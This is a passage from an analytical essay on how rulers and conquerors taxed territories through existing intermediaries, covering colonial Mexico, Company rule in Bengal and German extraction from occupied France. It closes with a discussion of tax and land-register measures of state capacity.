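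Garfias and Sellars add a one-off cost of switching to direct rule, because encomenderos had weapons and might resist. Suppose switching costs 50 pesos and the ruler values a peso next year at 0.9 of a peso today. The switch then pays only if it brings in at least 5 extra pesos a year, and the threshold rises from 0.84 to about 0.95. It rises further for a ruler who cares less about the future, so a conqueror who expects to lose the province soon has little reason to fight its intermediaries.

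The district pays the same tax under both contracts because the collector works hard under both, so only the division of the tax changes. At *q* = 0.9, the collector's average bonus falls from 10 pesos to 3.3, and the treasury gains the difference, minus the cost of mistakes. If the model is right, a rise in receipts after a switch to direct rule may come entirely from the intermediary's share, without any new taxpayers.

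The model also explains why some districts could stay illegible for centuries. Under the bonus contract, the ruler pays 12.5 pesos whatever the value of *q*, so better information saves nothing. Under the dismissal contract, raising *q* from 0.9 to 1 is worth another 4.4 pesos a year. A ruler therefore has a reason to pay for censuses and local offices where officials already collect, or soon will. As a result, two similar districts can diverge if one starts slightly above the threshold.

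The 2021 draft sets the collector's basic wage at zero and gives him a bonus that only repays his effort. Taken literally, this simplification undoes the argument, because the post is worth no more to him than what he could get elsewhere, so he would not mind losing it. Mayshar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a wage that leaves even a shirker better off than a man without the post. The flaw is easy to fix, and real corregidores presumably earned salaries worth keeping.

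Mayshar and colleagues also apply their model to a king and his provincial governors, who may hide revenue instead of shirking. They argue that Egypt's kings could judge harvests from the level of the Nile flood, so governors could hide little and could lose their posts. In southern Mesopotamia, each city's elite could see what its own fields produced but a distant king could not, and the cities repeatedly resisted unification. This fits the theory, but comparing a few ancient civilisations cannot rule out other explanations, because they differed in many other ways. Mexico offers a better test because *q* rose suddenly in some districts of a single colony.

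### Mercury and silver

Mexican miners at first refined silver by smelting, which required lead imported from England and a great deal of fuel. In the 1550s they began to use the patio process. They mixed crushed ore with salt and mercury, which bonded with the silver, and then heated the mixture to leave pure metal. Only three known places in the world could supply mercury in quantity, and almost all of Mexico's came from Spain. From 1559 the Crown was the only legal seller.

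Refiners used about a pound of mercury for each mark of silver (roughly 230 grams), so royal officials could estimate a district's output from the mercury it bought and compare this with the silver that miners declared for tax. Officials could also use mercury sales to judge, to some extent, how the surrounding villages were doing. A busy mine paid wages and bought food, salt and fuel, so its neighbours could afford their tribute. If a collector blamed a shortfall on a poor year, officials could now check his claim against mercury sales.

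Mercury sales were an imperfect gauge of silver output. The ratio of silver to mercury varied with the ore and the refiner's skill, and miners with rich ore and plenty of firewood could still smelt the ore without mercury and smuggle out the silver. Officials could also learn little from the sales about a village that had few ties to the mine.

To test the effect, Garfias and Sellars followed 144 districts from 1520 to 1650 and recorded, for each decade, the share of each district's encomiendas that the Crown had taken over. About one district in eight had a mine. They compared the change in mining districts after the 1550s with the change in the other districts. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the patio process the Crown's share would have kept changing at much the same pace in both groups, as it had before the 1550s.

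The 2021 draft of *Fiscal legibility and state development* reports that, after the patio process arrived, conversion to direct rule rose about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than in others. The difference fell to 13 points after controlling for climate, altitude, distance from Mexico City and the date of first contact with Europeans. The authors' 2024 summary of the published version also reports a faster transition in mining areas.

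But the patio process also made poor ores profitable, so the Crown may have wanted firmer control of districts that had become richer. Garfias and Sellars tested this with cochineal, a red dye made from insects and the colony's most valuable export after silver and gold. Between the 1580s and the 1620s, its price in Seville rose from 59 to 173 pesos per arroba (about 25 pounds). The boom made cochineal districts more valuable without making their output easier to observe, and conversion to direct rule did not detectably speed up there. The estimated effects of the full price rise are between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

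This result is weaker than it seems. Given the draft's margins of error, the full price rise could have increased direct rule by as much as 12 points, which is close to the estimate for mining. The boom also came a generation or more after the patio process, when the Crown had already taken over many of the easier districts.

The Crown's attempt to tax cochineal is better evidence that production of the dye was hard to observe. In about 1608 Spain imposed an export tax of roughly 14 pesos per arroba. Official revenue from the dye collapsed, and the black market boomed. The Crown had no equivalent of the mercury monopoly with which to track how much dye people were making.

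Mining could also have weakened indirect rule because an encomendero who could make money from silver had less reason to fight for his tribute, a mechanism Garfias and Sellars describe in their work on population. The patio process presumably created more such opportunities, so the Crown would have met less resistance in mining districts even if it had learned nothing from mercury sales. The cochineal comparison does not rule out this explanation, because small producers made the dye and it may not have offered encomenderos the same income.

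The authors also checked whether the effect was larger where the Crown had known least beforehand. It seemed to be larger in districts far from Mexico City and in those that had never paid tribute to the Aztecs, whose records the Spanish had taken over, but neither difference was statistically significant once they added their controls. The 15-point gap is fairly solid, but the evidence that legibility caused it is therefore more circumstantial.

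The prediction about later investment has even less support. In the draft, Garfias and Sellars measured the distance from each district to the nearest royal treasury, an office with its own accountant and treasurer. The Crown opened new treasuries at San Luis Potosí in the 1620s and at Guanajuato and Pachuca in the 1660s. By the 1770s, the average distance had fallen more for mining districts than for others, by about 30% of the overall average. But with controls the difference was no longer significant, and in one sample it changed direction. When they measured proportional changes, the difference nearly disappeared.

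The draft's distances are also wrong. It puts the average district 8,553 walking hours from Mexico City, which would be about 8,500 kilometres even at one kilometre an hour. At most, the distances can be used to compare districts. The Crown also had a simple reason to build treasuries near mines, because the silver was there. The summary of the published article instead reports that the Crown placed more post offices in the affected areas.

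### Direct rule over fewer people

Legibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the Crown also took over many districts that had no mines. Over the first century of Spanish rule, the Indigenous population of central Mexico fell by around 90%, mostly because of disease. Garfias and Sellars (2017) argue in *From Conquest to Centralization* that this collapse made direct rule easier in two ways. Survivors were less likely to rebel, so the Crown had less need of encomenderos to keep order. And because each household owed tribute, encomenderos lost income as people died, which left them with less reason to defend their encomiendas and less money to do it.

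They tested this with population figures for up to 158 districts at four dates between 1550 and 1645. When a district's population fell by about 60%, the share of its encomiendas under the Crown rose 8 percentage points more than the general trend.

Causation could also have run the other way, since encomenderos who overworked people and took their food may have helped to kill them. To deal with this, Garfias and Sellars used an instrument, something that affects population but should have no other connection with who collected tribute. Their instrument was the weather that preceded outbreaks of *cocoliztli*, an epidemic disease that killed vast numbers of people in the sixteenth century and tended to appear when heavy rain followed a severe drought. One explanation is that rodents crowded around the remaining food and water during the drought and infected each other, then spread into fields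 and houses when the rain returned. Garfias and Sellars note in their essay that the disease may instead have been a form of salmonella, but their method depends only on the link between weather and deaths.

Tree rings record how wet or dry each year was, so they show which districts had come out of a long drought one or two years before a known outbreak, and how sharply conditions had swung from dry to wet. Districts with a bigger swing lost more people and came under direct rule sooner. By this method, a 60% fall in population raised the Crown's share of encomiendas by 29 percentage points.

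This is more than three times the first estimate. The paper suggests that errors in the old population figures had hidden much of the effect, and that *cocoliztli* was unusual in killing healthy young adults, the people most able to rebel. This may be right, but drought can also affect tribute directly. If harvests failed and villagers could not pay, encomenderos became poorer even where nobody died, and some of the 29 points would be due to the drought rather than the epidemic. The study allows for each district's average conditions and their variability, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

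The Yucatán peninsula, in the south-east, was the main exception. Its Maya population remained relatively dense and tied to its villages, and encomiendas flourished there well into the eighteenth century. Spanish control had been tenuous until the mid-1540s. The peninsula had few precious metals and poor soil, and it was far from the main trade routes. It could offer settlers little except tribute and labour, so the Crown kept granting encomiendas to attract them.

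This is what the theory predicts, but Yucatán differed from central Mexico in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the outcome was due to population. Yucatán also has no usable tree-ring records, so it is excluded from the part of the study that relies on drought. A similar institution lasted a long time in Nuevo León and Saltillo, on the northern frontier, which was sparsely populated but where the danger of rebellion remained high. If the same explanation holds for both regions, the threat of revolt mattered more than the number of people.

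Tribute from central Mexico must have fallen steeply as households died out, during the decades when the Crown was replacing encomenderos with its own officials. Judged by revenue alone, Spain would have appeared to be losing control of the country.

Counting converted encomiendas is a limited measure of reach. It records only who had the right to collect, and a district with one large encomienda under the Crown and one small one in private hands scores 50% regardless of how many people lived in each. Salaried officials also did not always behave like salaried officials, and corregidores in Peru were accused of pocketing tribute. In the second half of the seventeenth century, the Crown began to auction these posts. A man who had bought his office had to recover the price, which made him more like a tax contractor than the dismissible employee in the model.

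### When tax reform weakened policing

In the late eighteenth century, the Crown tried to centralise its empire further. One of its tax reforms stripped provincial elites in Mexico of the money they had been extracting from local taxpayers. Garfias and Sellars (2018) argue in a draft of *When State Building Backfires* that this weakened the Crown's hold on the countryside. Elites who no longer profited from local taxes had less reason to risk money and men to put down unrest. Peasants could see that the elites and the government had fallen out, so they expected a revolt to meet less resistance.

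Garfias and Sellars could test this using droughts, which made peasants desperate at times unrelated to the reform. They found that centralising taxes made small peasant revolts more likely when drought struck. According to the textbook site PoliSciData's summary of the version published in 2022, the new tax demands fell on particular elites, who then became less willing or able to suppress popular movements. Their later book project, *How State Building Backfires* (Garfias and Sellars 2023), extends the argument to rulers in general, who are especially tempted to centralise when they face a foreign threat.

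The same reform can therefore improve a ruler's finances and weaken the ruler's ability to keep order. Higher receipts appear in the accounts from the first good year, but the loss of control may go unnoticed until a harvest fails. Soifer warns against assuming that a state able to tax can also coerce. The warning applies to Mexico because the Crown had relied on the same people to tax and to coerce, and replaced them only as tax collectors.

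In *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire*, Martinez, Chiovelli and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about revolts in the same period. They studied the intendants, new provincial governors whom the Crown introduced at different dates across Spanish America. They found that intendants raised Crown revenue considerably by strengthening the state's presence in the provinces and breaking the power of local elites. Rebellions by Indigenous people, whom those elites had exploited, became less common.

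Both findings could be true. An official who stops a local strongman from exploiting villagers removes a reason to revolt, but he may also remove the person who would have put the revolt down. Villagers might then be more peaceful than before when they have enough to eat, but more dangerous when they are hungry. The two studies also cover different reforms and different areas, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Neither study supports a rule that direct collection makes a ruler's control firmer or weaker.

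The elites' co-operation seems to have depended largely on whether they got anything in return. *Building Fiscal Capacity in Colonial Mexico* (2013) attributes it to the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, which exposed the weakness of a system that let each region leave the cost of defence to the others. The reforms were most successful in the regions most open to attack, where elites had most to gain from a stronger Crown.

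Where they gained less, higher revenue could provoke political opposition. Martinez and colleagues used the names people gave their children to trace attitudes towards Spain, and found that the intendants had increased hostility among elite Creoles, people of Spanish descent born in the Americas. The researchers think this hostility may have contributed to the movement for independence.

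## Conquerors who take over a working tax administration: Bengal and occupied France

The Spanish Crown took generations to put its own collectors into Mexico. A conqueror can raise money much sooner if the defeated country has a working tax administration whose staff are willing to stay, as the Normans found when they inherited the English geld lists. The English East India Company relied even more on existing staff when it took over the revenues of Bengal in 1765, as did Germany when it drew on the French treasury and central bank from 1940 to 1944. Both soon received very large sums from taxpayers they could not have found or assessed themselves.

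To judge how much of the tax administration's reach belonged to the conqueror, we need to know who received the money, who could change the rules for raising it, and what would have happened if the officials had stopped working. We can't judge this from the size of the sums.

### The grant of 1765

The Company was a London trading corporation with its own army. It beat the nawab, or governor, of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and a coalition that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. He could hardly refuse, but the grant was still useful because it gave the Company an authority that landholders and clerks were used to obeying.

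Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, told the directors the following month what he thought it was worth. In millions of rupees a year:

25.0 revenue − 6.0 civil and military costs − 4.2 for the nawab − 2.6 for the emperor = 12.2 clear gain

That forecast, about £1.65 million, was far too hopeful, since military costs rose and the Company's own employees pocketed much of the money. By 1773 the Company had to borrow £1.4 million from the British government.

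Clive left tax collection to the men already doing it. Muhammad Reza Khan, an experienced official of the nawabs, ran the revenue of Bengal from Murshidabad, and Shitab Rai ran that of Bihar. District officers, hereditary registrars called *kanungos*, and village accountants worked under them. Most of the money came through *zamindars*, landholders who collected rent from the peasants and passed on a share. Few of the Company's employees could read the Persian accounts. An English Resident at Murshidabad supervised the system, but he mostly saw what Reza Khan's staff chose to show him.

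The Company did control the money once it arrived. It soon cut the nawab's allowance, and in the early 1770s it stopped paying the emperor, and nobody could make it resume. The peasants probably noticed no change in who collected the rent, but within a decade the two men whose authority had made the revenue legitimate had lost all or part of their shares.

### Collecting through a famine

The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Some later historians think the true figure was much lower. The dispute is hard to settle because the Company had no list of the people it was taxing, although it did have a list of its receipts, which Hastings sent to London.

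| Year | Net collections in Bengal (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70 | 13.1 |
| 1770–71 | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.3 |

Two years after the famine, revenue was slightly higher than before it. Hastings admitted that one would have expected it to fall with the population, and explained that it had been "violently kept up to its former standard". This was done partly through a charge called *najai*, which made a village's survivors pay for neighbours who had died or fled. If a third of the payers had gone and the demand on the village stayed the same, each survivor owed 50% more. Peru's tribute rolls had the same effect on shrinking communities, but more slowly.

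The Company seemed to be governing Bengal very well in 1771 by the test of regular revenue. The figures do show that revenue still came in from the villages under terrible conditions, but the old network of landholders and agents collected it. The directors in London could conclude from the table that the province had recovered, when many of its fields were going back to jungle.

### From auctions to a permanent tax

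The Company had begun sending English supervisors into the districts in 1769 to find out what the land produced and who kept it. In 1772 Hastings dismissed and arrested Reza Khan, moved the revenue office to Calcutta, and auctioned the right to collect in each area for five years. The auctions were meant to show how much revenue the land could yield, but the bids showed only what bidders hoped to collect. Speculators offered more than they could raise, some zamindars overbid to avoid losing their estates, and arrears piled up. When the contracts ended in 1777, the Company went back to agreeing the revenue demand one year at a time, mostly with the zamindars.

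After twenty years, the East India Company was still guessing how much tax Bengal could bear. In the 1780s James Grant, its chief keeper of revenue records, argued from the old Mughal accounts that landholders and Indian officials had been concealing enormous sums since 1765. John Shore, the Company's leading revenue expert, studied much the same accounts and concluded that Bengal could not bear a heavier demand. Both men were competent, and they would not have disagreed so widely if either had had a reliable survey.

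Shore wanted a ten-year trial because he thought the government knew too little to commit itself for ever. The governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, replied that the Company had already spent twenty years collecting information. He also expected landlords to improve their estates if they could keep the gains, much as Roman Egypt's flat charge made land more valuable. In March 1793 he declared the existing assessments permanent, an act known as the Permanent Settlement. It fixed the demand on Bengal, Bihar and Orissa at about 26.8 million rupees a year, which officials took to be roughly nine-tenths of the landlords' rents. They had worked this out largely from past collections, without measuring the fields.

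The Company now knew which estate owed what sum on what date, and around a dozen great families owed about half of Bengal's land revenue. But the Company did not know how many peasants lived on each estate, how much land each of them farmed, or what rent they paid. Cornwallis made this harder to find out, because he also abolished the kanungos' office and left the village accountants working for the landlords. The government began recording tenants' holdings field by field across the province only after a tenancy act of 1885.

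The government's main weapon against landlords who defaulted was to auction their estates. Historians usually estimate that between 1794 and 1807 estates carrying about 41% of the revenue of Bengal and Bihar went up for sale. This gave the government power over the landlords, but it had less effect locally than the figure suggests. The buyers often included the zamindar's own agents, who knew what the land was worth, or a relative secretly holding it for the old owner. Peasants could also withhold their rent and let the landlord default. In 1799 the government widened landlords' powers to seize the property of tenants who owed them money, because it could not collect revenue without the landlords.

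The Company received the revenue and could change the terms as often as it liked until it chose to bind itself. It could also remove any single official, as Reza Khan's arrest showed. But if the accountants and the landlords' agents had refused as a group to cooperate, the Company's soldiers could not have worked out who owed what, even though they could have seized crops and taken hostages.

### How France paid

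The German occupation of France lasted only four years, and the French state that served it was far better informed than the zamindars' agents. Under the armistice of 22 June 1940, which WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice* reproduces in English, German troops occupied the territory north and west of a demarcation line. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government moved to Vichy, in the unoccupied south, and kept formal authority over the administration of both zones. Radtke-Delacor, in *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich*, a comparison of the German and French economic administrations, explains that Article 3 gave Germany "all the rights of the occupying power" in its zone. The phrase was deliberately vague, as Hitler had struck out a reference to the Hague Convention, which limits what an occupier may do. Article 3 also required the French government to instruct all its offices to carry out German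 orders and co-operate.

The armistice made France pay for the occupying army. Germany set the charge at 20 million Reichsmarks a day, far more than the army cost, and fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about half. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, describe how the money moved:

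1. The Banque de France, the central bank, advanced the French government the daily charge, at first 400 million francs.
2. The government credited it to a German account at the same bank.
3. The Germans spent the francs in France on food, machinery, wages and whatever else they wanted.
4. The government collected taxes and sold bonds to soak up the new money, so that it could repay the bank and hold down inflation.

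French officials called this last part the "circuit". Over the whole occupation, taxes covered 30% of the government's total spending, borrowing 36% and new money 34%. The Germans did not have to collect any of it from French households themselves. Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, told the French negotiators that the Germans could buy the whole of France with such sums.

| | Payments as a share of GDP | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | French GDP (billion francs) |
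|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 19.5% | 81.6 | 419 |
| 1941 | 36.8% | 144.3 | 392 |
| 1942 | 36.9% | 156.7 | 424 |
| 1943 | 55.5% | 273.6 | 493 |
| 1944 | 27.9% | 206.3 | 739 |

The first and last rows understate the shares because they compare part of a year's payments with a full year's output. If the right comparison is with half of 1940's output and two-thirds of 1944's, the shares become about 39% and 42%, though prices were rising so fast that these are only rough guides. The 1943 figure overstates the share because official GDP leaves out the black market. Occhino and colleagues cite an estimate that the black market averaged 20% of GDP, and adding it would lower the 1943 share to about 46%.

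The payments also include what Germany bought on credit. Under a trade agreement, the French side paid its own exporters in francs, and by the end of 1943 Germany owed 118.8 billion francs. The payments exclude looting, most of it in 1940, which took another 154 billion francs' worth of goods at 1938 prices.

After adjusting for inflation, France handed over the equivalent of 111% of its 1939 output. Germany's reparations between the wars, which Hitler denounced as ruinous, came to 83% of one year's output. Occhino and colleagues also quote an estimate that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equalled 40% of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that France supplied 42% of that occupation revenue. France alone therefore provided about 17 marks for every 100 that Germany collected at home.

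### Fifteen hundred supervisors

A popular claim is that 1,500 Germans ran France, a country of forty million, with the help of 6,000 German policemen. Granneman (2006) copies it from a *New Yorker* review of Tony Judt's history of postwar Europe. Radtke-Delacor gives more exact figures from archives. The German military commander began with about 1,500 administrative officials for the occupied zone, which had over 20 million inhabitants, or at least 13,000 per official. A third of these officials worked at the Paris headquarters, the Hotel Majestic. By the summer of 1944, after transfers to the eastern front, 1,180 were left for almost the whole country.

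These numbers leave out the army, the police and a separate German organisation for arms production. The 1,500 men supervised France's civil administration, which is a smaller job than holding the country by force, and they could do it because French officials did the administrative work. The French ministry of industrial production alone had 29,937 people in September 1944, about 25 for every German in the military commander's administration a few months earlier.

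The Germans had planned to govern through French officials. Werner Best, the SS officer who headed the administrative section, called this "supervisory administration". It required fewer German staff, and the planners hoped that the French would accept German orders more readily from French officials. In Mann's terms, Germany used the French state's infrastructural power and supplied the despotic power itself.

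### Who could change the rules

Germany decided how much France paid. It lowered the charge to 300 million francs a day in May 1941, when it had more francs than it could spend and wanted French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan firms. After it failed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, it needed everything it could get, and it raised the charge to 500 million in December 1942. The Germans also put a commissioner over the Banque de France and sent a special unit to make the banks declare their gold and foreign currency.

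The French decided how to raise the money and which of their own people paid, although their laws needed German approval in the occupied zone. They extended the tax on farm profits, whose yield rose from some 30 million francs to over a billion in 1942. They also pressed the banks to buy government bonds, and short-term bonds rose from a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90% by the end of 1943. But the French could not choose taxes that made German purchases more expensive. When they proposed a heavy tax on the profits of firms exporting to Germany, the Germans insisted on a low one.

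The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, an account of the 2008 article by the same three economists, argues that the French government "voluntarily" gave far more money and labour than the armistice required, because its leaders expected Britain to surrender and wanted a good place in a German Europe. "Voluntarily" seems too strong, because the 2006 paper records French protests over the charge and bargaining to reduce it. But it also reports that most of the political class thought collaboration was in the national interest, and that ministers preferred paying to being governed directly by Germans.

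### If the officials had stopped

French officials could have resisted without a strike by letting prices rise, since the charge was a fixed number of francs and inflation would have reduced its value. Germany could have raised the charge or changed the exchange rate, but further inflation would have eroded each adjustment. The finance ministers rejected the idea because they feared that inflation would ruin bondholders, discredit the state, and leave France weak after the war. Yves Bréart de Boisanger, the governor of the Banque de France, said that on purely financial grounds he would soon have demanded that the government suspend payments. He did not, because he believed in reconciling France and Germany.

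If he and his colleagues had refused, the 1,500 supervisors could not have assessed French farmers or run the bond market. Germany would have had to bring in thousands of administrators it didn't have, or go back to looting. It also held nearly a million French prisoners of war, whose families gave any French official a reason to hesitate. A refusal would probably have deprived Germany of a great deal of revenue and caused the French a great deal of suffering, which is roughly how the ministers defended themselves afterwards. Germany could extract revenue on this scale because it left the French state intact. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2008), the economists concluded that the payments were probably about the most a victor can extract while doing so.

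### Evasion and the expected end of the war

Ordinary people resisted more than officials did, though not always for political reasons. By 1944 wages had risen by about 60% and official prices by 150%, which cut the buying power of wages by over a third. People worked less and sold more on the black market. The French government tried to detect untaxed trade by requiring cheques for any payment above 3,000 francs. It got little help from the Germans, who paid higher wages than French law allowed and whose soldiers were keen black-market customers.

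Occhino and colleagues built a model of the French economy to estimate what the occupation cost. In the model, wage and price controls alone produce much of the fall in work and output, without any deliberate slowdown by patriotic workers. The total burden was equivalent to a 20% cut in consumption for twenty years, with government spending and the payments to Germany accounting for about 16 percentage points. The model unrealistically assumes that people foresaw the course of the war.

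Labour was harder to collect than money. France had 134,518 civilian workers in Germany in November 1942. The Vichy government introduced compulsory labour service the following February, and by the autumn there were 649,000. By August 1944 the number had risen only to 654,782. Many young men had joined the resistance to avoid the draft, but Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, was also shielding workers in French factories that supplied him, so it is unclear from these figures how much evasion contributed to the standstill. Still, the draft was harder to hide than the use of bank deposits to pay for tanks, which savers might never learn about.

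The bond market gives the best evidence of what people expected. Until early 1943, investors paid similar prices for Vichy's bonds and for older ones issued by the Third Republic, the regime that fell in 1940. From then on the older bonds cost more, because a liberated France might refuse to honour Vichy's debts. Savers also became less willing to lend for long. Short- and medium-term debt made up less than half of the total until the end of 1942 and 60% by August 1944. In the autumn of 1943, after Allied bombers hit Nantes, bank deposits shrank and the black market in gold boomed. According to Radtke-Delacor, some of Vichy's technocrats abandoned the regime in the winter of 1942–43, at about the time the bond prices diverged.

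Yet payments to Germany peaked in 1943, the year when the French stopped expecting German control to last. Investors could demand shorter loans, but the banks had few other places to put their money, and the tax offices kept working. Revenue alone would therefore have made German control look strongest that year.

### Does conquering a modern economy pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman used the occupation of France and four other cases to argue that a ruthless conqueror can profit from an industrial country. Many scholars had assumed that modern nationalism would make people strike, sabotage and fight until an occupation cost more than it yielded, which Liberman calls the quagmire view.

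Liberman replies that economic development helps the occupier too. A rich country has more to take, and its people have strong reasons to co-operate because they depend on wages, railways and rations that an occupier can cut off. France fits this well, since a factory worker in Paris needed a ration card, while a subsistence farmer can hide his grain and ignore the capital. Liberman blames the decline in French output more on shortages of raw materials than on resistance. Occhino and colleagues note his finding that Germany exploited Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway at even higher rates than France.

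Liberman measures the gain by comparing the share of output a conqueror takes from the occupied economy with the share it mobilises from its own. If it takes 20% abroad and 40% at home, each unit of conquered output adds half as much to its strength as a unit of its own. He thinks that counting a conquered country as worth half a committed ally is, if anything, cautious. His calculation leaves out the cost of the war and other states' responses. With those included, he agrees that conquest usually loses money, and Nazi Germany is hardly an exception.

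Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that Liberman weakened the case for the quagmire view but finds problems with his evidence. Liberman's cases include only countries that a conqueror had already beaten and subdued enough to start extracting from. A population that fights hard before defeat will probably keep resisting afterwards, so the sample favours countries that were easy to subdue. France, for example, fell in six weeks. Nobody knows what German officials would have collected from Britain, but Brooks suspects it would have been much less than they took from France.

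Brooks also disputes the only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in eastern Europe, which Liberman counts as a gain. Brooks cites an estimate that the whole Soviet empire cost 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64% of the spending in eastern Europe, and a 1988 report that put the annual subsidy to the region at $17 billion. Liberman answers that the subsidies were smaller than what these countries spent on their armies, which served Soviet purposes. But the Soviet Union had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and it could hardly count on their soldiers in a war. Brooks's argument is stronger, and it implies that a government can hold a country firmly for forty years and still lose money on it.

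Liberman also concedes that conquest was unprofitable in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, and he blames both failures on a lack of ruthlessness. The Ruhr comes closest to testing what happens when officials stop working. The German government told its officials and railwaymen to refuse French orders and paid people to stay idle. The occupiers got little coal until the government, with its currency collapsing, called off the campaign that September. This suggests that a modern administration can deny a conqueror revenue, but only while somebody can afford to support the people who refuse. Liberman's explanation is less satisfying because ruthlessness is hard to measure except by whether the occupier succeeded.

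In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Those are fair questions about conquest in general, but Liberman's claim is about advanced industrial economies, and none of the four places was one.

Brooks's main argument is more damaging, because he accepts Liberman's logic but argues that rich economies have changed. Firms now spread production over many countries, depend on alliances with foreign partners, can invest abroad more easily, and rely more on knowledge. In 1940 Germany could seize a French factory and most of what it needed to run. A conqueror today might get a plant that makes one component for a product assembled elsewhere, and the plant's owner could build its next one in another country. Brooks does not think any one of these changes is decisive, and he argues from theory, since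 nobody has recently conquered an economy of this kind. His conclusion covers only the most advanced countries. A conqueror that wanted wheat, oil or rent from peasants could still do what the Company did in Bengal.

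## How well tax and register data measure a state's reach

France's payments to Germany peaked in 1943, after French investors had stopped expecting the occupation to last, so revenue would have been a misleading measure of German control that year. Political scientists who compare modern states have a similar problem, because they mostly have to use tax figures, land registers and censuses to infer how far a government's decisions take effect.

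Researchers have turned tax and register data into numerical measures that cover most of the world. They did not design these measures to judge conquerors. The measures describe the state that operates in a territory regardless of who gives it orders, so occupied France would probably have scored well on most of them. But the researchers have learned a great deal about how tax and register data mislead, and most of it applies to a conqueror's records too.

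### Soifer's three readings

In *State Infrastructural Power*, the political scientist Hillel Soifer identifies three ways scholars use Mann's concept. Some mean the central state's capabilities, such as trained officials and information about the population. Others mean territorial reach, or how far and how evenly the state's institutions extend across the country. A third group means the state's effects on society, such as whether people in a village live differently because of it.

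The choice of what to examine can change the conclusion about a state's reach. Soifer compares two studies of Mexico's attempt to transform its people through schooling. One examined teachers' relations with local communities. The other examined their relations with the education ministry and found that the state had achieved more of its aims.

Soifer treats all three as necessary, so he multiplies them:

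Infrastructural power = capabilities × territorial reach × effects on society

If any term in this formula is zero, so is the total. A conqueror with a full treasury and able clerks, but no way of acting outside the capital, therefore has no infrastructural power by this measure. Soifer admits that the last term is awkward, because one can observe a state's effects only after it has acted.

Soifer also warns against equating a state's resources with its capabilities, though a researcher may have to use money or staff as a stand-in. A well-known study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin used income per head as a sign of state strength, and Soifer objects that this captures none of the three meanings of infrastructural power. Poor countries might have more civil wars simply because potential rebels have less to lose.

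*Measuring State Capacity in Contemporary Latin America* (Soifer 2012) adds two warnings. Researchers should avoid inferring a state's power from the results of its programmes, because those results also have other causes. They should also not treat direct rule as a measure of strength, because they could then never test whether it makes states stronger. Using the Crown's share of Mexican encomiendas to measure reach is open to this second objection.

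### Tax totals and the mix of taxes

Researchers most often measure a state's power by its revenue, usually as a share of GDP. This makes some sense, because a widespread tax takes a lot of administrative work. But Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, call total revenue a noisy indicator. The total reflects a political choice where a state could easily collect more, and some kinds of revenue take far less administration than others.

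The mix of taxes helps with the second problem. Soifer divides the share of revenue that comes from taxes on income and wealth by the share that comes from customs and natural resources. Suppose two governments each raise 20% of GDP. The first gets 12 points from income and wealth taxes and 4 from customs and resources, while the second gets 2 and 16:

12 ÷ 4 = 3

2 ÷ 16 = 0.125

A government that raised 1.2% of GDP from income and wealth and 0.4% from customs would also score 3, although it collects very little. Soifer acknowledges the problem but thinks it is small in practice, because countries' receipts from trade taxes and income taxes are only weakly related. He also measures tax per person, excluding customs, export duties and the profits of state monopolies.

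A government may collect most of its income tax from a few large employers, so even a high share of income tax does not prove that officials can find most people.

### Land registers

D’Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2023), in *Cadasters and Economic Growth*, scored the land registers of 159 present-day countries for every year from 1000 to 2015. They multiplied three numbers:

- 1 if the state kept a cadastre, and 0 if it did not
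- 1 if the cadastre had maps, and 0.75 if it described the land only in words
- the share of the country's territory that it covered (anything above 90% counts as 1)

A written cadastre covering 40% of a country therefore scores 1 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, about the size of a typical reform in the data. Adding up the scores over the whole period gives China 980 years of cadastral experience, Egypt 613 and the median country 48.

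They then compared each country's GDP before and after it changed its cadastre, allowing for earlier growth and for shocks that affected all countries in the same year. Between 1950 and 2015, moving from no cadastre to a full one was associated with an immediate rise of about 2% in GDP per head. They describe this result as suggestive and not necessarily causal, partly because some countries introduced cadastres while recovering from a crisis.

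D'Arcy and colleagues found that better cadastres had no detectable effect on revenue from property taxes or from direct taxes in general, but were followed by a clear rise in indirect taxes such as those on sales. They suggest that secure owners spend more and that more businesses register. A government can apparently map every field without collecting more direct tax from the owners. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) uses the cadastre that Napoleon began in France to argue that a register's effects on revenue may be limited to the local level when political conditions are unstable. A new conqueror usually governs in such conditions, so its treasury might gain little even from an excellent survey.

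A cadastre score can also stay high after the register has become inaccurate, because scorers mark a country down for decay only if a reputable source reports it. *Mapping the State* (Nistotskaya 2019) gives Myanmar as an example. The British cadastre there scores 1 until 1952 and 0.25 from 1953 to 2015, because a 2013 report found it outdated "in about 25%". If only a quarter was out of date, the score should be 0.75. The records also can't have decayed in a single year. Peru's officials were still using Toledo's tribute assessment more than fifty years after he made it, so the lack of a reported problem is weak evidence that a register is current.

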